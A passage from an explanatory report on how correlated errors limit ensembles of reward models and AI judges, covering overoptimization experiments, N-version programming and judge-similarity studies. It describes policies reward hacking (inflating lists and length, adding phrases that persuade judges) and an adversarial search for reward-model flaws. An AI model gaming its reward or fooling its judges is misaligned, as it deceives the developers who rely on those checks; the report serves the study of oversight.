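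Afrin and Shihab also give a version that needs no assumption about extreme values, for scores on a bounded scale. It adds a term that grows with log K and with the largest error the scale allows. When they applied it to school maths problems, they used 80 pairs of answers to estimate the variance, and the estimate was so uncertain that every guarantee equalled the maximum possible error. They calculate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

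The search bound also applies to a search that uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, provided that the condition on extreme errors still holds given the search's history so far. The preprint explicitly excludes policy training in which that condition can fail. Values of σ² and ρ from the starting policy's answers may not describe the answers that training makes more likely.

### How many sources a panel is worth

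The variance formula also gives the effective number of sources. J correlated sources have a mean error as variable as that of

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As J grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| ρ | 4 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.65 | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 1.54 |

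The ceiling exists because averaging can remove only the source-specific part of the error, leaving a variance of ρσ² however many sources are averaged. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, traces this remaining variance to portfolio theory, where buying shares in more companies does not protect an investor from a fall in the whole market. Real panels can come close to the bottom row of the table. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four reward models from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put the equivalent figure for three leading AI judges from different companies at 1.41.

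This number describes the variance of an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. They also found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable.

### When every source is wrong

When sources only pass or fail an answer, the errors that produce no disagreement are those that every source makes. The all-wrong rate measures how often these errors occur. Chen proves that, with three or more sources, this rate cannot be calculated from the individual error rates and the correlations between pairs of sources.

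A small example proves this. Three sources are each wrong half the time, and separate coin tosses determine whether the first two are wrong. The third could follow any of three rules. It could err whenever that makes the total number of errors even, err according to its own coin toss, or err whenever that makes the total odd.

| Rule for the third source | All right | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | A unanimous verdict is |
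|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total is even | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | always right |
| Own coin toss | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | right half the time |
| Total is odd | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | always wrong |

Under all three rules, each source is wrong half the time and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, so the errors of any two sources are uncorrelated. The sources also disagree on exactly three quarters of the items. A developer who knew the error rates, the correlations and the frequency of disagreement still could not tell whether to trust a unanimous verdict.

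The same gap remains with judges that are wrong far less than half the time. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of items and their errors are uncorrelated in pairs, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0 to 1% of items. Full independence would make that rate 0.1%, so assuming it could understate the true rate tenfold.

Chen measured a gap of this kind among language models that answer questions rather than judge answers. On a set of 330 competition maths problems, all 67 language models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%. The statistical model did not underestimate the rate for pairs of language models, but its underestimate grew as Chen added more.

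A simple mechanism would produce this pattern. Suppose every source is wrong on the same 5% of items, and each errs independently on 10% of the rest. Two sources are then both wrong on just under 6% of items, and adding more sources can never bring the share they all get wrong below 5%.

Sources can all make the same error without sharing a flaw. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports items on which all 32 AI judges contradicted the human label, but notes that errors can also cluster because some items are harder than others. Replacing a judge may remove a flaw that comes from shared training data, but it will not help much with an item that nearly everyone finds hard.

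### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N programs from one specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes, and the system acts on a vote among the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again now that language models have made programs easy to write.

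Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, 9 at one and 18 at the other, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

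The researchers needed an outside reference to detect errors that the versions shared. In two earlier experiments, researchers had counted an output as correct if two versions agreed on it, so they could have missed an error common to both.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The reported test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common failures were not confined to one university, although the two groups worked far apart.

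About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically sound but gives wrong results in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake.

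Voting still made failures about seventeen times less frequent. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group's rate would have been about 0.000001.

The reply answered criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They objected that the experiment used a casual development process, a small problem and too little testing, and they pointed to a study of their own in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson responded that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They also argued against counting only identical faults, because many of their joint failures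 came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, but happened to cause failures on the same inputs. They could find no evidence that the critics' study had tested for independence.

They cite a later NASA experiment with 20 programs as confirmation (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). Its development method was close to the critics' own, and one of the critics took part. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that at the reliability required of life-critical software, no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent.

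Critics attributed broader claims to Knight and Leveson, who concluded only that independence failed for this particular problem and did not say that nobody should use the method. The comparison with feedback sources is also imperfect, and feedback sources are worse off in two ways. First, two programs that fail on the same input may produce different wrong outputs, which a voter can notice, but a pass-or-fail verdict has only one wrong value, so two sources that err on the same answer always agree. Second, the radar inputs were random and not chosen to defeat the most programs, whereas best-of-K and policy training favour whatever scores well, including answers that every source overrates.

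## What ensembles of reward models catch and miss

Developers who train an ensemble of reward models give several networks the same job and hope, as in N-version programming, that their mistakes will differ. The networks have less room to differ than the students' programs did, because they usually learn from the same human comparisons and often start from the same pretrained language model.

### Building an ensemble

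To make a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on human comparisons. This last stage is called *fine-tuning*. Repeating it with a new random seed produces another reward model and takes little compute. The seed sets the starting values of the new layer and the order of the comparisons in training. Everything else about the ensemble's members is the same.

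Developers can also give each member different data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tossed a coin for each member and comparison to decide whether that member would count the comparison twice or not at all, so each member learned from about half of the data. The most expensive method is to pretrain each member separately as well. The members then start from different weights, though they still learn from similar text and the same human judgments.

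Before combining the scores, developers have to put them on a common scale. A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to that prompt would not change the model's predicted preferences. Training therefore does not fix a zero point, and each model in the ensemble may have a different one.

This does not affect a ranking by the mean, because every answer to the prompt shifts by the same amount. It can ruin a ranking by the minimum. Suppose one model gives the correct answer of 4 three points and the polished answer of 14 none, while another gives them one and two points. The lower scores are 1 and 0, so the correct answer wins. If the second model's zero lies ten points lower, its scores become −9 and −8. They are now the minimum for both answers, the first model has no influence, and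 the polished answer wins. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss,

η(r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one and η is a small positive number. The term pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero.

### How the combining rules work

Suppose five reward models, now on a common scale, score the plain answer of 4 at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. In one case, the polished answer of 14 sways one of the models, and the five score it at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 6.0. In another case, it sways all five, and they score it at 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8.

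| Rule | Plain 4 | Polished 14, one member swayed | Polished 14, all swayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.86 | −0.60 | 1.46 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.99 | −0.82 | 1.59 |

When one member is swayed, only the mean prefers the wrong answer. When all five are, every rule prefers it.

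During training, the policy's reward is the members' combined score. If an ensemble of five uses the mean, raising one member's score by five points raises the reward by one point. If it uses the minimum, the reward rises only when the lowest score does, but a single member that wrongly gives a good answer a low score can also hold down that answer's reward. Penalizing the spread of scores rewards the policy for outputs that the members score alike, whether or not those scores are right.

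### The first tests against overoptimization

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues and treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the truth. This model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained five small reward models on those same labels, changing only the random seed. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree on a quarter of comparisons or more.

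The first experiments used best-of-K, with K as high as 12,500. With small models (44 million parameters) and clean labels, the ensembles' final true score was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single model. With noisy labels the advantage reached about 75%, which the paper's abstract gives as "up to 70%". The true score never fell when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing variance, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy.

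Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a penalty for drift. This common addition changes the reward for an answer y to

R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer and π₀(y) is the probability under the starting policy. A weight β of 0.01 was enough for either rule and cost no noticeable performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which held the policy back so much that its final true score suffered.

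The experiment also recorded how much the ensemble members disagreed. When the policy trained on their mean reward, the variance among the members almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. With noisy labels and a variance penalty in the reward, it grew by only about 20%. So a policy exploiting the mean did move towards outputs on which the members disagreed, which must happen for cross-checking to work. These figures are averages over many outputs, however, so they don't show whether the most disputed outputs were the bad ones.

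The design also can't detect errors about people's preferences that all the models share. If the 7-billion-parameter model overrates confident prose, the small models learn to do the same, and the experiment counts the resulting answers as good. It can detect only where the small models fail to copy the large one.

### Similar accuracy, different favourites

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in the same year. Their three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing news summaries consistent with the article. Two of these used human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times, which gave them 25 reward models per size.

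The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they agreed with the human label on an average of 71.4% of held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. They differed much more when the researchers optimized against them. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 26% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs and 43% if they came from the same run. Two random picks would match 1.6% of the time.

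The scores of the winning summaries show how much a shared pretraining run hides:

| Who scores the winner of best-of-64 | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model that picked it | 2.88 |
| Models from the same pretraining run | 2.63 |
| Models from other pretraining runs | 2.35 |

The picking model, other models from its run, and models from other runs all gave a random summary 0.67 on average. The picking model overrated its winners by 0.53 points relative to models from other runs. Comparison with models from its own run revealed 0.25 points of that, slightly less than half. The true inflation could be larger than 0.53 points, since models from different runs can also share errors.

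Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore performed better. The best of 64 summaries, as chosen by the average score of five such models at the largest size, beat the starting policy's summary on 90% of prompts. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and averaged 85.3% for single models. The rule for combining scores mattered less. With different pretraining runs, results ranged from 88.3% for the minimum to 90% for the mean. Taking the minimum, or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, did slightly better than the mean alone only for the smallest summary models.

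Pretraining made a bigger difference in reinforcement learning. The next table gives the average score of helpful-assistant answers after training on the mean of the smallest reward models' scores. A much larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, scored the answers.

| Source of the reward | Drift penalty 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
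| Five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining runs | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakens, the policy moves further from its starting point, and the scores in all three rows eventually fall. For ensembles from five pretraining runs, the fall comes later and is much smaller. With larger reward models, this evaluator's scores did not fall for ensembles of that type, but it had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. A second evaluator, a PaLM 2 language model that had not been trained on that data and was prompted to pick the better answer, detected more overoptimization. A held-out source can thus miss a problem because it learned from the same comparisons as the sources it checks.

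### Flaws that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that training strengthened even with the best ensembles. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data contained a list, and lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. After training on an ensemble of five reward models, each from a separate pretraining run, about half of the policy's answers contained a list. Three of the five reward models had the same effect when used alone to train a policy.

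Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, but the trained policy greatly exceeded those amounts. Training news summaries for factual consistency made them short and vague, with fewer numbers, because such summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong. All five ensemble members rewarded this, and ensembles improved results on the task only slightly.

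The likely reason is that the members extrapolate in the same direction. A reward model learns from human comparisons where the line between better and worse lies among ordinary answers, but those comparisons don't determine how it should score a summary twice as long as any ordinary one. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated their uncertainty well near that line but underestimated it far from the training data.

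This makes the combining rules fail. Suppose, for example, that the summaries in the data are at most 2 units long and raters slightly prefer the longer ones. Five reward models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per unit of length, and they apply the same rates to summaries longer than any in the data.

| Length | Mean | Minimum | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
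| 2 units | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 1.7 |
| 10 units | 10.0 | 8.0 | 1.41 | 8.6 |

Disagreement and the score both grow fivefold, and each of the three rules still rewards length without limit. Because variance rises with the square of length, subtracting half the variance would eventually stop the growth, but only at 50 units, which is far too late if readers lose patience at 3.

More fine-tuning runs would not remove an error that every run shares. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) justifies averaging mathematically. It bounds the difference in expected reward between two trained policies by the distance between their reward functions, measured on the starting policy's outputs, and from this derives how fast an average of reward models from different training runs converges. But that average approaches whatever the training procedure produces on average, so if every run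 learns to reward lists, the average will reward them too.

### Whether disagreement picks out bad outputs

These experiments show that combining reward models usually improves the result of optimization. But disagreement among the models can reliably warn a developer about a particular output only if the outputs they disagree on are the ones they score wrongly.

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement within an ensemble of reward models marks what the ensemble does not know, using ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model. Each selection method chose 4,096 summary comparisons to train on with human labels. If disagreement did mark gaps in knowledge, labels for the most disputed comparisons should have improved the ensemble most, but they helped no more than labels for comparisons chosen at random.

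Human labels are noisy, so Gleave and Irving also replaced them with the predictions of a reward model trained on the full data, which made the correct preference probabilities known exactly. They then ranked comparisons by how much the ensemble members disagreed and by the size of the error. The correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that more disagreement always came with a larger error. It rose modestly with more members and with larger models. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model made the members too alike. They saw a trade-off, since staying close to what the network has already learned lets fine-tuning work with few labels but also keeps the members similar to one another.

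Their comparisons used ordinary outputs, whereas a cross-check has to work on outputs that optimization has selected. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested both kinds. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model, which again stood in for the truth. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers from the starting policy and −0.70 on answers from a policy trained specifically to make the two models disagree.

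A large split was therefore a fairly good sign of a bad answer, while a small one carried almost no information. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training may add noise. This is compatible with Coste and colleagues' success with a variance penalty if the penalty helps mainly after the policy has drifted far enough to cause large splits.

However, the correlation of −0.70 may partly reflect the fact that answers the second model scores very low are usually bad. The paper defines the measure at that point as R₁ − λR₂, where λ is usually greater than 1, rather than as the plain gap between the two scores. When λ is greater than 1, the measure rises even if both scores fall by the same amount.

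### Searching for splits on purpose

Bukharin and colleagues turned this result into a way of finding and repairing flaws, which they call Adv-RM:

1. Choose a reward model to attack, with score R₁, and a second one for comparison, with score R₂.
2. Train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning. If an answer scores above the starting policy's average under R₁, its reward is R₁ − λR₂. Otherwise its reward is R₁ minus a large constant, so an answer that fails to impress the target is never worth producing.
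3. Keep the answers for which R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers.
4. Pair about 1,000 of them with good ordinary answers, label the ordinary ones as preferred, add the pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new model in the same way. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

The experiments used λ values of 8, 10 and 12, so the attacker gained most by finding answers that the second model scored very low. In the test where true quality was known, 93% of the attacks on the training prompts produced an answer that the target scored above average but whose true quality was very low, compared with 16% in a version that gave the two models equal weight. A gap between the two scores can come from a good answer that both models score highly but one scores much higher, and an attacker rewarded only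 for gaps will find many such answers.

The researchers then attacked three leading reward models of the time and asked four human annotators and AI judges to check the results. The annotators judged 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced which answer. The table shows the share of pairs in which the attacked reward model scored the attacking answer higher but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

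| Reward model attacked | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The three reward models had crude flaws. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. High scores also went to long answers with gibberish in the middle from the 70B Nemotron model, and to answers without punctuation from the 340B Nemotron model. The attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, which supports the premise that an output that sways one source often does not sway another. But the method guaranteed this result in one direction, because the attack on the 340B model used the 70B model for comparison.

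The middle row gives reason for caution about AI judges, because people preferred the ordinary answer in 83% of those pairs and Llama 405B did so in only 24%. Part of the difference may come from the scoring rule, which counted an AI judge's preference only if it stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped. Bukharin and colleagues add that the attacking answers may have fooled the AI judges too.

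With the repaired reward models, a policy could train for three times as many steps without reward hacking according to the paper's introduction, or two to three times as many according to its results section. The benefit was mostly stability, since the best quality that a policy reached improved only a little. The repair also used about three times as much computation as ordinary training, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. In the test on real preference data, the evidence for longer training comes from the two AI judges and the 70B reward model. All three had proved fallible in the attacks, so a check by people would have been more convincing.

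The method labels the 1,000 new pairs automatically, assuming that an answer is bad if the comparison model scores it very low. If the comparison model is wrong and the target is right, the repair trains the new reward model to repeat the mistake.

More fundamentally, this search cannot be expected to find an error that both models share. Suppose that both overrate an answer by c points. The attacker's reward changes by

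c − λc = (1 − λ)c,

which is negative for any λ above 1. With λ = 10, an answer that both models overrate by one point costs the attacker nine points. The search therefore moves away from shared errors, and when it stops finding anything after two rounds, that tells us nothing about how many of them remain. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly.

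### What the newer ensembles add

An ensemble may beat a single model only because it has better members. Afrin and Shihab could not rule this out when they first compared one reward model with a group of four, so they then tested all 31 groups that can be formed from five reward models, using the same school maths answers for each. Compared with the average single model, the full group reduced the winning answer's overstatement by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). The share of problems for which it picked a correct answer rose by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8). Both effects are probably real, but reducing overstatement does not necessarily improve the choice of answer by much.

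The rules again made little difference. A correct answer was available for 44 of the 120 test problems. The minimum and the disagreement penalty each picked a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean for 12, and the best single model for 9. None differed from the mean by a statistically clear margin, but as with CARE, the test could have missed a modest advantage.

Other researchers try to get the benefit of an ensemble without having to run several models. WARM, a weight-averaging method, trains several reward models and averages their parameters to make one network. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead starts from a single network and makes eight copies of some of its layers. One copy is always active, while a router chooses among the other seven for each piece of text. After training, the method merges the copies back into one network by a weighted average.

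In their reinforcement-learning tests on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, versions that activated four or six of the routed copies generally kept a higher true score than WARM or ordinary ensembles of four. Reward hacking still occurred, and the true score fell after its peak. The reward models were also weak. On one set of human comparisons, the ordinary single model matched the human label 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and the best merged model matched it 57.6% of the time. These results may not hold for more accurate reward models.

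Merging reward models also removes the disagreement that cross-checking relies on, because a merged model gives only one score. It may be harder to exploit than a single ordinary model, but a developer who wants to use disagreement as a warning has to keep the separate models and run them too.

Another way to add variety is to draw the members from different model families. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, did this with language models that answer a question about each output, which this report calls AI judges. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on school maths and asked each judge, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability of "Yes", averaged over the judges. One judge was the policy itself, and the other three were frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families.

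One low probability pulls down an average of logarithms more than an ordinary average. If three judges say "Yes" with a probability of 0.9 and the fourth with 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.29. This should make it difficult to win by persuading only some of the judges.

When the policy was its own only judge, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in a short run. In a much longer run, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Using the four judges together made the reward smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way late in training. The policy had found reasoning templates that most of the judges endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

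The word "most" leaves open the possibility that one judge still objected, in which case a separate alarm might have caught what the average missed. In this experiment, a few true answers protected the policy better than three additional judges from other families did. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single judge and showed it the true answer in a small share of the evaluation prompts, which largely prevented the collapse. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer and declined only slightly when 1% did.

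## How independent AI judges are of one another and of human raters

Cross-checking relies on feedback sources making different errors on ordinary outputs. Developers often try to achieve this with AI judges by choosing models from different companies, as Rentschler and Roberts did. Researchers have tested how well that works by giving many models the same items and counting how often they get the same ones wrong.

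### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. In the main dataset, MNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

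The nine judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the MNLI items, and the errors of any two judges had a correlation of 0.39 on average. Under the effective-number formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31), and the first five alone were equivalent to 1.96.

To find out how independent judges would have performed, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items with low, moderate and high disagreement among people. Kohli then simulated 10,000 votes on each item, drawing each judge's verdict independently at those rates. The table compares the simulation with the real panel. SNLI is the same task as MNLI with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose which of two hypotheses better explains some events, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two chatbot answers.

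| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge, unlike the one with independent judges, is slightly unfair to the panel, since nobody can identify the best judge without gold labels. Item difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 6.8% of the MNLI gap. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. But human disagreement may be a poor measure of what AI judges find hard, so difficulty could explain more of the gap.

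All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges all chose the same label on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those, so 29 of the 51 shared errors were unanimous. On the other 22, the judges were split between wrong labels.

Disagreement still helped locate errors. When the judges split, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, and about 250 of the panel's 280 errors were on split items. But the judges split on 68% of all items, so a developer who checked every split would have reviewed most of the dataset and still missed the 29 unanimous errors.

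Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' answers left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Adding more judges did not help much either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* reports between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes from 32 judges on the same three human-labelled datasets.

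### Why better voting rules closed so little of the gap

Kohli tried to recover the lost accuracy by weighting the judges' votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree, without gold labels. It did worse than a plain majority on MNLI, because a judge that shares the group's mistakes looks accurate when compared with the group. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. The best result from either method was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene recovered 10.5% of the lost accuracy. A third method, which chose weights to cancel correlated errors, recovered 20.6% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

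On MNLI, the majority was wrong on 28.0% of items and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1%, so on 22.9% of items at least one judge was right but outvoted. Fixed weights can correct those items only if the same few judges are usually right on them. These judges had similar error rates, and which ones were right varied from item to item, so the weights stayed close to equal.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from judges that together provide about 2.2. The experiments support this for the three methods tested, but a rule that picked the right judge for each item could have reached 94.9%. Chen tried to build similar rules for choosing which model should answer each question. The best of four attempts captured 9% of the possible gain, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. In another attempt, a language model read each question and a summary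 of every model's strengths, then sent all the questions to the model that was best overall.

### Whether the errors are really errors

In these datasets, a judge's answer counts as an error if it differs from the human majority's. Suppose 45 people call a pair of sentences neutral, 40 call it a contradiction and 15 say that one implies the other. If nine judges all answer "contradiction", that counts as nine errors, even though 40% of the people gave the same answer. Kohli also drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. At least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items.

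Ambiguous items inflate the correlation somewhat but do not explain most of it. If they did, the correlation should largely disappear on the 179 clear items, but the effective number rose to only 2.67 on those. RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, gave the lowest effective number in the table.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined far more models by using answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly.

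On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both got wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others, and unrelated models would tend to pick them too. Comparing pairs of models with one another is more informative, because every pair had the same plausible wrong options.

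Kim and colleagues used a regression to separate the factors associated with agreement on errors. The last row below sums their coefficients for a pair of models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

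On Helm, high accuracy mattered much more than a shared company. Models from different companies can also be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer passes whenever the grader makes the same mistake. The inflation was often largest for models from the grader's own company. Models more accurate than the grader scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the answer key was mistaken.

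### Judges and the models that resemble them

Several earlier studies found that AI judges favour their own outputs, so a common precaution is to use a different model as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether a judge also favours other models that resemble it.

They needed a measure of resemblance that accuracy does not inflate. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes all good models look alike. Their measure, CAPA, is

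κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has m options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, chance agreement is

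p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1).

For two models that average 0.7 on four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, κ is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. Unrelated models score 0, and identical, fully confident ones score 1.

Goel and colleagues asked 39 models 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once with the options removed. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure similarity between models. Nine AI judges then marked the written answers as right or wrong without seeing the solutions. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and was statistically significant for all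 nine.

In one example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

The study does not establish that similarity causes the higher marks, and Goel and colleagues say that testing this would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. One simple explanation, which also fits the answer-key experiment by Kim and colleagues, is that a judge without a solution has to rely on its own answer, so it passes the mistakes it would have made itself. If a policy and its judge come from similar models, the judge may therefore miss the policy's honest mistakes even before training has selected anything.

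### Why accurate models might err alike

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for chance. If this trend continues, better judges will make fewer errors, but a larger share of their remaining errors will produce no disagreement.

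The cause is uncertain. Developers train on overlapping data, and some research has found that the internal representations of capable models are converging. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions made models only slightly more similar, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason. Using a different network architecture did not seem enough to restore variety.

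Faults in the test could also produce some of the trend. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 2% of four-option questions, and two models both give the true answer to those. On the other questions, they err independently and choose among the wrong options at random. If each model errs on 30% of the other questions, the two give the same answer in 46% of the cases where the key marks both wrong. If each errs on only 5%, the figure rises to 93% because the faulty questions now make up most of those cases, even though the models' real errors are still independent. A developer who sees accurate judges marked wrong together should therefore check the answer key before replacing the judges.

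### When every model fails

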